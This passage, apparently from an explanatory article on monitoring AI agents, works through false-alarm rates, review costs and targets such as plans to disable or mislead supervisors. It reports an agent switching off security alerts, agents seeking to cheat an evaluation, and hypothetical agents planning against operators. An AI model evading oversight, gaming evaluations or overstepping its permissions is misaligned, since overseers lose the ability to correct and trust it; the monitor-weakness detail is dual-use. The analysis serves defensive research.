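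*PreAct-Bench* found the same problem in real monitors. It assumed that 8 per cent of cases end badly, a figure borrowed from the share of malicious requests in user traffic because that was the closest available stand-in for a rate of misconduct by models. It called a monitor informative if it missed no more than a quarter of the bad cases and at least 70 per cent of its flags were right. No monitor met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 14 per cent of the bad cases, but just 35 per cent of its flags were right. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31 per cent of the bad cases.

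Gemma's results imply a false positive rate of about 14 per cent. If a million tasks included 100 harmful plans, Gemma would raise about 140,000 flags and catch 86 of the plans. GPT-5.4's measured false positive rate was zero, but the test included at most 1,000 harmless sequences, so the true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 false alarms in a million tasks.

How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what happens after each one. Suppose an alarm automatically holds a job while another program checks it, the delay costs $2, and holding a harmful job always prevents the harm. With one real plan per 112 flags, holding the flagged jobs is worthwhile if a harmful plan would cost more than about $224. With the general planning detector, the plan would have to cost more than about $12,000. Cancelling the job or waking an engineer costs more, so it requires better evidence.

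### What the monitor should look for

For warnings within a task, the best target is planning that includes a step to change, avoid or mislead whatever oversees the agent. Engineers would need to identify that aim in the plan, but not the agent's ultimate motive. A coding agent trying to get a test suite to pass and one trying to spread its own software library would both set off the monitor if they planned to disable the supervisor.

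An incident at OpenAI shows why monitors shouldn't rely on motive. On 3 October 2026, an employee told an agent not to send any messages about a task, and the agent took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. It may have been trying to obey. A monitor looking for hostility might have found none, but one looking for plans to change the alerts would have had something to detect, if the agent had planned the step at all.

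Engineers could also build a monitor for one known kind of misconduct. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. Goodfire notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, so such a probe might have been relevant there. It would be less useful against an agent that was trying to keep itself running without cheating. Monitoring for one kind of misconduct makes false alarms easier to control, but it also makes new kinds easier to miss.

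Planning in general has the opposite strengths. Engineers can get reliable examples of it from mazes and timetables, and they don't have to guess what form a dangerous plan will take. It is also a sensible target for agents that shouldn't need to plan. Suppose a million tasks are mostly copying figures from invoices, and only 2,000 involve planning, including the 100 harmful ones. The same planning detector would flag about 11,900 tasks and catch 95 harmful plans, or one for every 125 flags. That rate is nearly as good as the specialised detector's among the company's other agents.

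Scope means how far a plan extends beyond the task, in time or in the systems it would affect. It can be a useful warning sign because large gains in power usually require long plans, while most ordinary jobs involve only a few files and end the same day. Permissions and network logs also provide an independent check on which systems an agent has accessed. But many legitimate projects have a wide scope, and the coding agent's edit has a narrow one, since it changes a single line.

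Suppose that 30,000 of the original million tasks involve plans that reach beyond the assigned systems, including 60 of the 100 harmful ones. A detector with the planning detector's error rates would flag about 38,200 tasks and catch 57 harmful plans, or about one for every 670 flags. Scope is a poor reason to raise an alarm, but it is a good way to decide which alarms to review first. A plan to disable a supervisor for one night can be reviewed later than a plan to disable it across every server the company owns.

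Comparing a model with its own baseline is most useful before a release. Suppose the old version hides 100 harmful plans in a million tasks and the new one hides 1,000. The detector for planning against oversight raises about 10,100 flags for the old version and 10,900 for the new one. Most flags are still false, but if the tasks are independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 300. So the company could tell that something had changed without knowing which flags were real.

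But it would not know what had changed. The false positive rate might have risen from 1 to 1.08 per cent because the new version represents supervisors slightly differently, and that would add the same 800 flags. Engineers would have to remeasure the rate for each version on tasks they knew were harmless. A baseline is also reassuring only if the model was safe when they measured it, because a model that had been planning against its operators from the start would show no change.
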